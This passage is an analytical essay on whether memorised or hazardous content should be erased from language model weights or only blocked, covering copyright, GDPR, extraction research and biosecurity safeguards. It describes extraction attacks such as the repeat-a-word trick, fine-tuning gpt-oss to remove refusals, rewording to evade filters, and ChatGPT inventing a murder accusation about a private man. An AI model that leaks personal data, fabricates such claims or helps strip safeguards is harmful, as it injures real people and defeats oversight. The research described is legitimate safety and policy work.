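The difficult cases are works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose a model produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts and something different each of the other 999 times. Lemley and Cooper think the passage is like the unvisited planet, and comes into existence when someone produces it. If it were already in the model, the other 999 texts would seem to be there too, along with every other text the model could produce. That would be more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.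 Lemley and Cooper compare the weights to ingredients rather than a finished product.

They also give the best objection to this argument. Each of the other 999 texts might have a chance of only one in 100 million, so another 1,000 attempts would produce 999 new ones, but the memorised passage would probably appear again. Training made that passage much more likely than the others.

The test's result also depends on the decoding procedure. A passage with a one in 1,000 chance of being output can still be far more likely than any other continuation. A procedure that draws tokens at random will usually miss it, while one that searches for the most likely sequence may return it every time. Unless courts specify which procedure to use, the same model could count as containing a copy for one user but not for another.

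*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) uses a weaker test, under which a model has memorised a text if its chance of producing a near-exact copy is too high to be coincidence. The paper compares the model to a jukebox that works by chance, which may still contain the song you wanted even if it sometimes plays a different one. By this standard, the passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts is clearly in the model.

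Cooper co-wrote both articles, and the two articles agree about the technical facts. Lemley and Cooper accept the coincidence standard as a test of memorisation but doubt that it is also the legal test. They think a model can hold enough information to generate a work without holding a lasting copy of it. *The Files are in the Computer* offers a more stable standard, because changing the decoding procedure doesn't change which texts are in the weights. The test of easy extraction fits better with what authors stand to lose, because a passage that takes 1,000 attempts to extract is unlikely to replace many sales.

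### Do the weights hold only patterns?

Other critics reject the idea of copies in the weights altogether. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that weights are not a readable store of training data, and that extraction depends too much on the prompt to show what the weights contain. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan carries some information about what the person saw, but a separate system has to turn it into a recognisable image.

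Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, since the model being tested writes the text itself. A properly designed test also rules out the prompt as the source. Larroyed's *The Fallacy of the File* (2025) objects to the metaphor of memory. Lemley and Cooper reply that the metaphor may mislead, but that "memorisation" also names something researchers can measure.

Lemley and Cooper have the better argument on whether the weights contain a copy. Calling the weights "patterns" doesn't show that they hold no copy, since a sound recording also consists of patterns until a machine plays it. The critics have a stronger case about what the law *should* say. Lemley and Cooper sympathize with that case and would prefer a rule based only on whether a model generates infringing output. They expect the answer under current law to depend on the model and the work, and they call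 that answer "unsatisfying".

They complain that a company can't easily know whether it has broken the law, since a new extraction technique could later show that a model contains a copy that nobody can find today. They also object that the rule would burden open-weight models most, because each download would make another copy of every memorised book, while a company that hosts its model makes comparatively few copies of the weights. Okoń also warns that treating memorisation as infringement favours closed models.

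Open distribution makes memorised text more of a problem, because a developer cannot filter what downloaded copies of a model produce, though Lemley and Cooper see no reason to think open models more problematic merely because of how developers distribute them. But the number of infringing copies would be a poor measure of the harm, because each download would count as one even if no one ever looked for the book in it.

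Congress could change this by limiting infringement to copies that reach people, though Lemley and Cooper fear that industry lobbying would make the result worse. Courts could also limit infringement this way without new legislation. Some have held that the brief copies a computer makes while streaming a film are not fixed, and a court might extend this to text that stays inside a model. The comparison is strained because streaming copies last for seconds, while weights can last for years.

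### Filter, license or retrain

Even if a court finds a copy in the weights, a company has two defences under American law that depend partly on whether it prevents the model from outputting the text. The first is that courts excuse trivial copying, and they consider how noticeable the copy is. A film that shows a painting briefly and out of focus may not infringe, even if the whole painting is visible. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court could treat a book the same way if safeguards make it very hard to extract from the model, though no court has yet done so. The second defence is fair use, which could protect a memorised copy that affects only how the model writes new text. This defence would be weaker than it is for the training files, because the company sells access to the model.

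| Legal view | Hosted model with an effective filter | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Only outputs can infringe | The filter is enough | Publishing the weights copies nothing, but users' outputs may infringe |
| The weights are a copy if extraction is easy | The filter supports a defence; otherwise, license the easily extracted works or retrain | Every download copies those works, and no filter comes with the weights |
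| All memorised text is a copy | The filter does not cure the infringement; license or retrain | Every download copies every memorised work |

Licensing works best where one organisation represents many authors. OpenAI, for example, could negotiate with GEMA for many songs at once. But no single body can license everything on the internet, and Lemley and Cooper think negotiating separately for each text would cost too much. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026) warns that a rash judgment in *Like Company* could push Europe towards a licence-based economy in which foreign multinationals offer AI as a service, without settling how to share the revenue with creators.

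A company that wanted to license only the memorised works would first have to find them. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of graphics-processor time to test Llama models for memorised text from about 0.1 per cent of the books in the Books3 collection. At the same rate, testing all of Books3 would take one processor more than a thousand years, and Books3 is a small part of those models' training data. A company could split the work among many processors, but it would have to repeat the search for each new model.

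A court can also order a company to destroy infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has asked for this in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. Destroying a whole model over a few memorised articles would be drastic. Removing only the articles would be more proportionate, but unlearning often leaves text that can be recovered, and retraining the model without them costs far more than unlearning.

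A developer can act more cheaply before training by removing duplicate copies of each text, since repetition makes memorisation more likely. This would reduce the amount of text at issue under either view that treats weights as possible copies, and leave less for the filter to catch. The model may still memorise some texts, so a developer who expects courts to follow the Munich ruling would still need licences for the works the model is most likely to memorise, such as famous songs and novels.

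## Must personal data be erased from a model, or is blocking it enough?

Copyright doesn't cover telephone numbers, so it can't help Susan. If she lived in the European Union, she could turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the processing of personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, and processing includes storing it as well as collecting, using or disclosing it. A company that stored her number would therefore need a legal ground for doing so, even if nobody ever saw it.

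The GDPR also gives people rights over the data a company holds about them. Under Article 16 they can have inaccurate data corrected, and under Article 17 they can have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company had no legal ground for processing it. Article 18 is closer to blocking. If someone disputes the accuracy of data, for example, the company may have to stop using it while it checks, but can keep storing it. Such a restriction is mostly either temporary or something the person chooses instead of erasure.

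These rights clearly cover a file of training text that contains Susan's number. They cover the model only if its weights contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether weights do.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI), concludes that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. In its example, a model splits the name of a woman, Mia Müller, into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains information about her. The weights record only how tokens relate to each other, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü". EU courts have treated vehicle numbers and internet addresses as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property, and the paper argues that nothing in the weights does this.

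On this view, Susan can demand that a chatbot's inputs and outputs be erased or corrected, but not anything in the model. A company may also lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

The argument from tokens is insufficient because the digits of a telephone number also mean nothing separately. They identify Susan's phone only when they are in the right order. If the weights make one sequence of digits far more likely than any other after "Susan's phone number is", they connect that sequence to her.

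HmbBfDI's better argument is about effort. Under EU case law, data counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The paper says that extracting training data takes expertise, may be illegal in Germany, and requires access to the original training data to check the results. This argument was more plausible in July 2024 than it is now, since researchers have got a commercial model to recite most of a novel for less than $3 without any trick. A stranger could also check Susan's phone number by ringing it, without access to the training data. The paper is right, though, that a correct number in a reply doesn't prove the model memorised it, since models sometimes produce real numbers by chance.

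The paper also rejects a comparison with encrypted files, on the ground that no key restores all the training data. The law firm VISCHER replies, in *Language models with and without personal data*, that the prompt is the key, and that whether anyone is likely to use it depends on the application. Susan has a complaint if a prompt produces her number, even if no prompt restores all the training data.

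Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, took a different view from Hamburg. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that weights are mathematical objects but says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in them. A model counts as anonymous, and so escapes the GDPR, only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training data directly from the model or obtain it by asking the model questions, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

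The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. Suppose a model is trained on the details of a million people. Each attempt to extract a person's details has a 5 per cent chance of success for 100 of them and no chance for the rest. The average chance is one in 200,000, but someone who makes 20 attempts to get the details of one of those 100 people has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

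The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists output filters among the safeguards that may help a company justify using a model whose weights contain personal data. A filter does not make such a model anonymous, because anyone assessing whether it is anonymous must also consider people who get direct access to the weights.

In 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued guidance that follows the EDPB but is more practical about remedies. Where a model contains a person's data, the CNIL prefers retraining but allows effective filters if retraining would be disproportionate. It also recommends general rules against producing personal data rather than a blacklist of people who have complained. Under a California law, AB 1008, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

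| Position | Do the weights contain personal data? | What can a person demand? |
|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI, 2024 | No | Erasure or correction of inputs and outputs |
| EDPB, 2024 | Yes, unless obtaining it is very unlikely | Erasure, if the GDPR's conditions are met; a regulator may even order deletion of the model |
| CNIL, 2025 | Yes, unless obtaining it is very unlikely | Retraining if proportionate, otherwise an effective filter |
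| California, 2025 | The system does, if it can output it | Deletion, but with large exceptions |

California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the state's privacy law excludes much publicly available information. Susan's number came from public web pages, so she might have no right to have it deleted.

### A court ruling and a proposed amendment

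In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on comments that a banking agency, the Single Resolution Board, had passed to a consultancy with names replaced by codes. IAPP's *AI training and special category data after the SRB case* takes the ruling to mean that whether data identifies someone depends on who holds it. A company that stores an encrypted copy of a model but can't run it might therefore hold no personal data. That argument is much weaker for anyone who can type a person's name into the model and read the answer.

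Two months later the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. National governments rejected the new definition in the position they agreed in October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides must then negotiate. For now, the EDPB's opinion is the most authoritative guidance on models, though it doesn't bind the courts.

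The governments did accept a rule that would let developers block sensitive data, such as health information, that they cannot reasonably erase. The Council of the EU's February 2026 draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), requires a developer who finds such data in a model to remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer must instead protect the data from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the October position keeps this rule and applies it only to sensitive data that got into the training data incidentally.

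An ordinary output filter would not satisfy the February wording, because it would not stop the lender's model from using an applicant's multiple sclerosis to lower her score. If the final law keeps this wording, the lender would have to prevent that use as well as disclosure.

The rule does not address ordinary data such as Susan's number. Still, a regulator that lets a company block somebody's medical history instead of erasing it would find it hard to insist that a company retrain a model to remove a telephone number.

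The privacy group noyb objects to another part of the amendment, which would let companies rely on their own "legitimate interest" when they process personal data for AI. In *AI* (2026), noyb warns that companies' profits would generally override people's rights. KIberblick reads the text as preserving the existing duty to weigh the two against each other. Both say the text refers to the GDPR's right to object, and a successful objection is one of the grounds for erasure.

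### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

noyb, which is based in Vienna, has brought two complaints that test the right to correction. In the first, filed in Austria in April 2024, a public figure complained that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block data about him in replies to certain prompts, but not the date alone, so a block would have withheld other information about him too.

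The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man with no public role who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of any such crime. But the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

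ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people and stopped generating the story. noyb argued that this was not enough, because a company may not hide false information from users while still processing it internally. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision.

noyb's argument has some support in the EDPB's opinion, which says that people may be able to extract *inaccurate* personal data from a model because the model has inferred it statistically. But it is unclear what OpenAI would have to erase. Probably no page in the training data said that the man was a murderer. The model seems to have combined a few true details with the usual shape of a news story about a crime. If OpenAI deleted every page that mentioned him and retrained, the new model might still answer the question by inventing something else, with even less to go on.

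The wrong birthday raises the same problem. A model with no record of someone's date of birth can still produce one, since its training data contains millions of dates after the words "was born on". A model that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or checks a reliable source before answering, would help both men. This kind of false statement causes harm when people read it, so a measure that reliably prevents the statement is enough. Erasing the man's data isn't necessary, and the model could still produce the false statement afterwards.

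Falsehoods that come from the training data are an exception. Suppose a newspaper wrongly names Susan as a fraudster, prints a correction, and the model learns only the first article. The model then holds a false claim about her that a lender's system might use without stating it. It would be worth removing the article from the next model's training data, and also adding the correction, because other copies of the accusation may remain.

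### What a blocked name costs other people

The bluntest way to block information about someone is to block their name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Several other names had the same effect, including those of an Australian mayor and an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had made false and damaging claims.

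These blocks stopped the false claims, but they also stopped ChatGPT from writing anything true about those people or anyone with the same name. If 400 people share a name and one of them asks for a block, the other 399 lose a service without being asked. ChatGPT might fail on a teacher's class list because one pupil has a blocked name. Someone could also hide a blocked name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

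A narrower filter avoids most of this. It could block a name only when it appears with an accusation of murder, or block Susan's phone number but not her name. Telephone companies reassign numbers, though, so the filter could eventually block the number of a new owner, such as a restaurant. Rewording also gets past a narrower filter more easily, which is a serious weakness when the filter is meant to block a false accusation and a smaller one when it is meant to block a number.

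### Orders to delete whole models

In the United States, which has no general equivalent of the GDPR, the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes gone much further than blocking. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage app company that had misled users about how it used face recognition, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from their photographs. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built from data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

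With both orders, the Commission wanted the companies to lose what they had gained from data they should not have taken. An output filter would have let them keep those gains. Neither order depended on a model revealing a photograph or a child's weight. The law on stolen trade secrets is similar, because the taking is unlawful whatever happens afterwards.

They were also aimed at models built largely from the disputed data. A general-purpose language model trains on billions of pages, and deleting it because of a few people's data would affect everyone who uses it. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators may order a model's deletion only if erasing part of the dataset is impossible and the order would be proportionate. They can consider the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, the cost, and whether the company could retrain the model instead. Susan could hardly expect such an order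 over one number. Patients whose clinic secretly trained a diagnostic model on their records would have a much better case.

### How easily do models leak personal data?

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known leak, which is now mainly of historical interest. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually switched to other text, some of it copied from the training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. About 17 per cent of the replies they tested contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and telephone numbers.

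OpenAI blocked that trick, and the model has long been out of date. More recently, in *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues studied which people are at risk by training models of up to 8 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with invented biographies and other sensitive material. How well a model memorised an item depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the whole training set, so a password that appeared once was at greater risk in a small collection than in a large one. Models could also forget material that appeared early in training and was not repeated later.

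This is fairly reassuring for someone whose details appear on one obscure page of a huge training set, but less so for Susan, whose number appears on several hundred pages, or for employees whose firm fine-tunes a model on a small collection of internal emails.

Granting one person's erasure request could expose the data of someone who never made one. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues retrained models without the email addresses that could be extracted from them, and other people's addresses then became extractable. The effect appeared in experiments with small models. It gives a company a reason to repeat its tests after each deletion, or to remove all private addresses from the training data at once.

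A model can also reveal something about a person without reproducing any data. Someone who has a copy of a person's record can test whether the model fits it unusually well, which suggests that the record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on the records of a cancer hospital's patients, the record's presence in that data reveals that the person was a patient there. A filter that searches for names would not prevent this.

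### Private facts that nobody stored

Erasing personal data from a model can't stop it from working out personal facts from what a user gives it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models comments by real users of the discussion site Reddit and asked the models to infer each writer's age, income, location and other details. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. Using the model cost about a hundredth as much as paying people to do the same work.

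In one example, the model read a comment about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn" and inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at some junctions. It needed only a fact about Melbourne that nobody would want to erase, not a record of the writer. The researchers had determined the right answers partly by reading the comments themselves, so the figures describe people who revealed enough for a careful reader to notice.

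*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, went beyond guessing people's traits to identifying them. Their system compared pseudonymous accounts with a large set of candidate profiles. In its best test, it correctly matched 68 per cent of the accounts, and 90 per cent of the matches it made were correct. The best older method, which did not use a language model, matched almost none.

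If Susan complains about her neighbours under a pseudonym, a model could connect the complaints to her public profile even if its developer had removed every page about her from the training data, because the personal information reaches the model through the prompt or a web search. A provider that hosts a model can refuse requests to identify people and watch for accounts that make thousands of such requests, but anyone can run an open-weight model without those limits. The GDPR still applies to a person or company that makes such inferences, except for purely personal use, even where nobody can usefully change the weights.

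### Does harm come from the combination?

KC, Neekhra and colleagues argued in *Beyond Disclosure* (November 2026) against looking for a single point at which harm to privacy begins. They accept that memorising personal data requires a legal justification, but think the harm grows as others extract the data, infer things from it or move it into a new setting. They rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

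They call a harm *compositional* if it meets three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful by itself.
2. Each step is necessary, so that removing any one would have prevented the harm.
3. The whole chain breaks the norms of the original setting, or a law protecting the information, and has a real effect on the person.

The main example is a cancer survivor whose national law allows her not to tell insurers about the diagnosis. She has switched on a chatbot's memory feature, and it saves her message that she fears the cancer will return. Later she asks the chatbot to help with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons. She submits it, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk.

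The second condition means that the chance of harm is a product. With invented figures, suppose the chatbot saves the conversation with probability 0.9, puts a revealing hint in the form with probability 0.2 if it has saved it, and the insurer's software acts on the hint with probability 0.5. The chance of harm is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09

or 9 per cent. Halving any of the three figures halves the risk, and reducing any of them to zero removes it. The chatbot's company could therefore protect her by keeping health conversations out of insurance forms, without erasing anything.

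The example is good evidence that harm doesn't require anyone to repeat the original words. It also shows why checking each company separately can miss the problem, since the insurer's auditors would see only a form the applicant submitted herself. But it doesn't show that storage is harmful. If she had deleted the two hints, the chatbot would still have held her secret, but she would have paid the normal premium. The insurer learned something about her health from the hints, so this is still a disclosure harm, and the insurer's use of the information made it worse.

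The first condition is also doubtful. KC and colleagues consider the objection that using the saved conversation for an insurance form already breaks the GDPR's rule that companies may use data only for the purpose they collected it for. They reply that the company's stated purpose, "personalised assistance", covers both uses. A regulator might well find that purpose too vague. One step would then have been unlawful, and an ordinary review could have caught it.

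An appendix describes a different case, in which the insurer's AI has access to the chatbot's model or memory and refuses cover to someone with terminal cancer. Nobody needs to read the conversation, so this is closer to harm caused purely by use. But a chatbot company that gave an insurer such access would struggle to defend it as lawful.

Both cases can arise through a memory feature, which stores notes outside the weights, where a company can find and delete them. They are therefore of little help in deciding whether to erase data from the weights. The case of the lender's applicant is more relevant because the model learned about her illness in training, but even there, removing her forum post might not have prevented the harm.

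### Private people and public figures

European law has accepted blocking in response to a request for erasure before. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Google could be required to remove links to old newspaper notices of a Spanish man's debts from the results of searches for his name, although the newspaper could leave the notices online. The notices harmed him because anyone who looked up his name would find them, and removing the links prevented that. The court added that the result might be different for someone with a role in public life.

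Susan's case is similar if the model stays on its provider's servers. She wants strangers to stop getting her number, and a filter for private telephone numbers would do that at once, with little downside for anyone else. Removing the number from the training data can wait until the provider next trains a model. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a meeting of researchers and regulators. The experts there agreed that most developers were using filters and that none routinely used unlearning or retraining to remove data. They also discussed saving up deletion requests until the next scheduled retraining. One warned that companies might be reluctant, because large deletions can damage a model and developers may update an old model instead of training a new one.

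A promise to remove the number later is therefore of little use without a date, and of no use if the provider publishes the weights first, because it can't recall the copies. The developer of an open-weight model has to remove private numbers from the training data before training begins. Medical details have to be removed then too, even for a hosted model, if the model might use them without stating them.

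Other people's interests count for much more when the person is a public figure. Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception to erasure where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A minister convicted of taking bribes should not be able to have the conviction removed from a model, and blocking his name would hide it just as well. He can reasonably demand that the model get the facts right and not give out his home address. A filter for private addresses protects him as it protects Susan, and still lets people ask about everything he did in office.

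## Is refusal enough for hazardous technical knowledge?

Suppose a model's weights hold the method for making a poison, or details of a flaw in a bank's software. The information harms nobody while it stays there. Unlike Susan's number, it isn't about a person who might object to the model holding it. The harm comes from disclosure, if somebody gets the method and makes the poison, or from use, if the model itself breaks into the bank. Perfect refusals and filters would prevent all the harm from disclosure without changing what the weights hold.

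Safeguards sometimes fail, so the case for removal depends on how much lasting harm a failure would do. The case is stronger for a poison recipe, which nobody can make a poisoner forget, than for Susan's number, which she can change if it leaks. A software flaw falls between the two, because knowing about it does little harm once the maker has fixed it and customers have installed the fix.

### What one leak costs

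The harm that a model adds in a year through disclosure is roughly

added harm = *P*(leak) × (chance of success with the answers − chance without them) × damage if the attempt succeeds

*P*(leak) is the chance that someone who means to do harm gets the answers, whether by tricking the model or by stealing its weights. The formula subtracts that person's chance of success without the answers, because a library book might have been enough. If the book is just as useful, the model doesn't raise the chance of success.

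In this invented example, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent for a hosted model and 60 per cent for an open-weight one. The answers raise the chance of success by one percentage point.

| Damage if the attempt succeeds (invented) | Added harm per year, hosted | Added harm per year, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000, a shop's website | £20 | £600 |
| £10 million, a hospital's computers | £2,000 | £60,000 |
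| £100 billion, an epidemic | £20 million | £600 million |

Even the open-weight model adds too little harm in the website case to justify an expensive removal. In the epidemic case, the hosted model adds £20 million of harm a year despite its safeguards, so removing the knowledge from that model could also be worth a great deal. Putting a price on an epidemic is crude, but the damage is so large that the exact price hardly matters. The other two figures matter more, and nobody knows either well.

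### How companies guard hosted models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines the two thresholds Anthropic uses to classify its models' chemical and biological capabilities. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* weapon of that kind.

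Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it prefers to assume that the model does.

For models at this level, Anthropic runs classifiers on conversations in real time and controls who may be exempt from them. It also pays people who report weaknesses, prepares quick responses to new jailbreaks, and protects the weights against theft. Only the last measure protects against a thief, who would get the weights without the classifiers. In July, Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk from Opus 5 in this area to be "low but still not negligible". Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm (Anthropic Transparency Hub, 2026).

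These measures suppress the knowledge but leave it in the weights, partly because Anthropic wants some customers to have it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos allows more of them, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first.

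The provider of a hosted model can also see how people use it. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Blocking an account prevents further help, but the user keeps any answers the model has already given.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

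A developer who publishes a model's weights can't block an account or add a classifier afterwards. So before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could make the model do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that any serious assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained it on biology tasks, letting it browse the web.

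Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took some of their training questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers had mostly used WMDP to check that a model had lost hazardous knowledge, but the OpenAI team used its biology and chemistry questions to make a model better at those subjects. They measured the result with other tests, because WMDP's multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model could guide somebody through a failed experiment.

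The altered gpt-oss was compared with a non-refusing version of o3, a hosted model from OpenAI. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. On four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On another set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

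Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models, and OpenAI released it. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the competing open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

The study also shows that testing only the released version would have been misleading. On one test of long written answers, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than human experts.

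However, comparing each release only with what already exists can miss how small increases add up. If every new model is three points more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though ten releases add thirty points. The reassurance is also temporary, because attackers can keep fine-tuning gpt-oss for years with methods that nobody had in 2025.

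Besides filtering hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of data it took from several biology datasets. To test whether this reduction mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without it. The two did about equally well on biology. A model can still learn a fact that appears in 50 papers instead of 100, so this result is compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, which removed documents on the targeted subjects instead of reducing the data for a whole field.

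### How much help is a model to a novice?

Critics of removal point out that much hazardous information is already public, and that having instructions is different from being able to follow them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model helps people go from having instructions to following them. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

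The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher proportion reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

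So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against an enormous benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence that they gave no help. The trial also provided materials and a laboratory, which a criminal would have to obtain and set up first.

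Models appear to help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biosecurity-related tasks that needed no laboratory. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

One explanation for the difference is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people pick up by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. This fits the finding that participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models frequently gave wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that they and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found this by going through the participants'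 conversations with the models. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often.

This makes the trial less reassuring, since part of what held the novices back has been disappearing. It also supports removing hazardous knowledge from models, because it suggests that a model's ignorance can be a real obstacle to its user. Even with better advice, a novice may not be able to finish the work, and only another laboratory trial could measure that. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, are less inclined to count on inexperience as a safeguard, because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

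### Medicine and defence need the same knowledge

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, uses two examples to explain why dangerous biology is hard to separate from useful biology. Scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. A model that knew nothing about pathogens or toxins would be little use for either kind of research.

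A filter can sometimes distinguish between uses of the same skill by taking account of what the user has supplied. Opus 5 lets every user look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that customers receive, because attackers do this more often. Both searches require much the same skill, so a developer who removed it from the weights would take it from defenders as well.

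Providers can also correct a filter quickly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards cautiously and passed blocked questions to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affected under 5 per cent of sessions. In biology, however, the filter caught almost everything. Constantin reports that in August, after several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules, Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent. If Anthropic had left biology out of the training data, it would have needed to train the model on the missing material to restore that knowledge. A filter that is too loose is harder to correct, because tightening it doesn't recover what has already leaked.

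Removal therefore makes the most sense for knowledge that is narrow, has few peaceful uses and could help someone kill a great many people. Developers of open-weight models should leave such material out of the training data, since anyone with the weights can undo a refusal. Leaving it out of a hosted model is also worth doing if little other knowledge is lost, because the model's weights could be stolen.

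In broad fields such as virology or computer security, removing hazardous knowledge would also remove too much useful knowledge. A provider that hosts its model can instead rely on classifiers, vetted access and secure storage of the weights. An open-weight developer has none of these protections after publication, so it has to test the most dangerous version an attacker could make and withhold the weights if that version is too dangerous. For knowledge whose misuse would do limited damage, refusal training is usually enough even in an open-weight model, although some people will remove it with further training.

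### Knowledge that nobody taught the model

A capable model can also work out dangerous things that nobody has written down.

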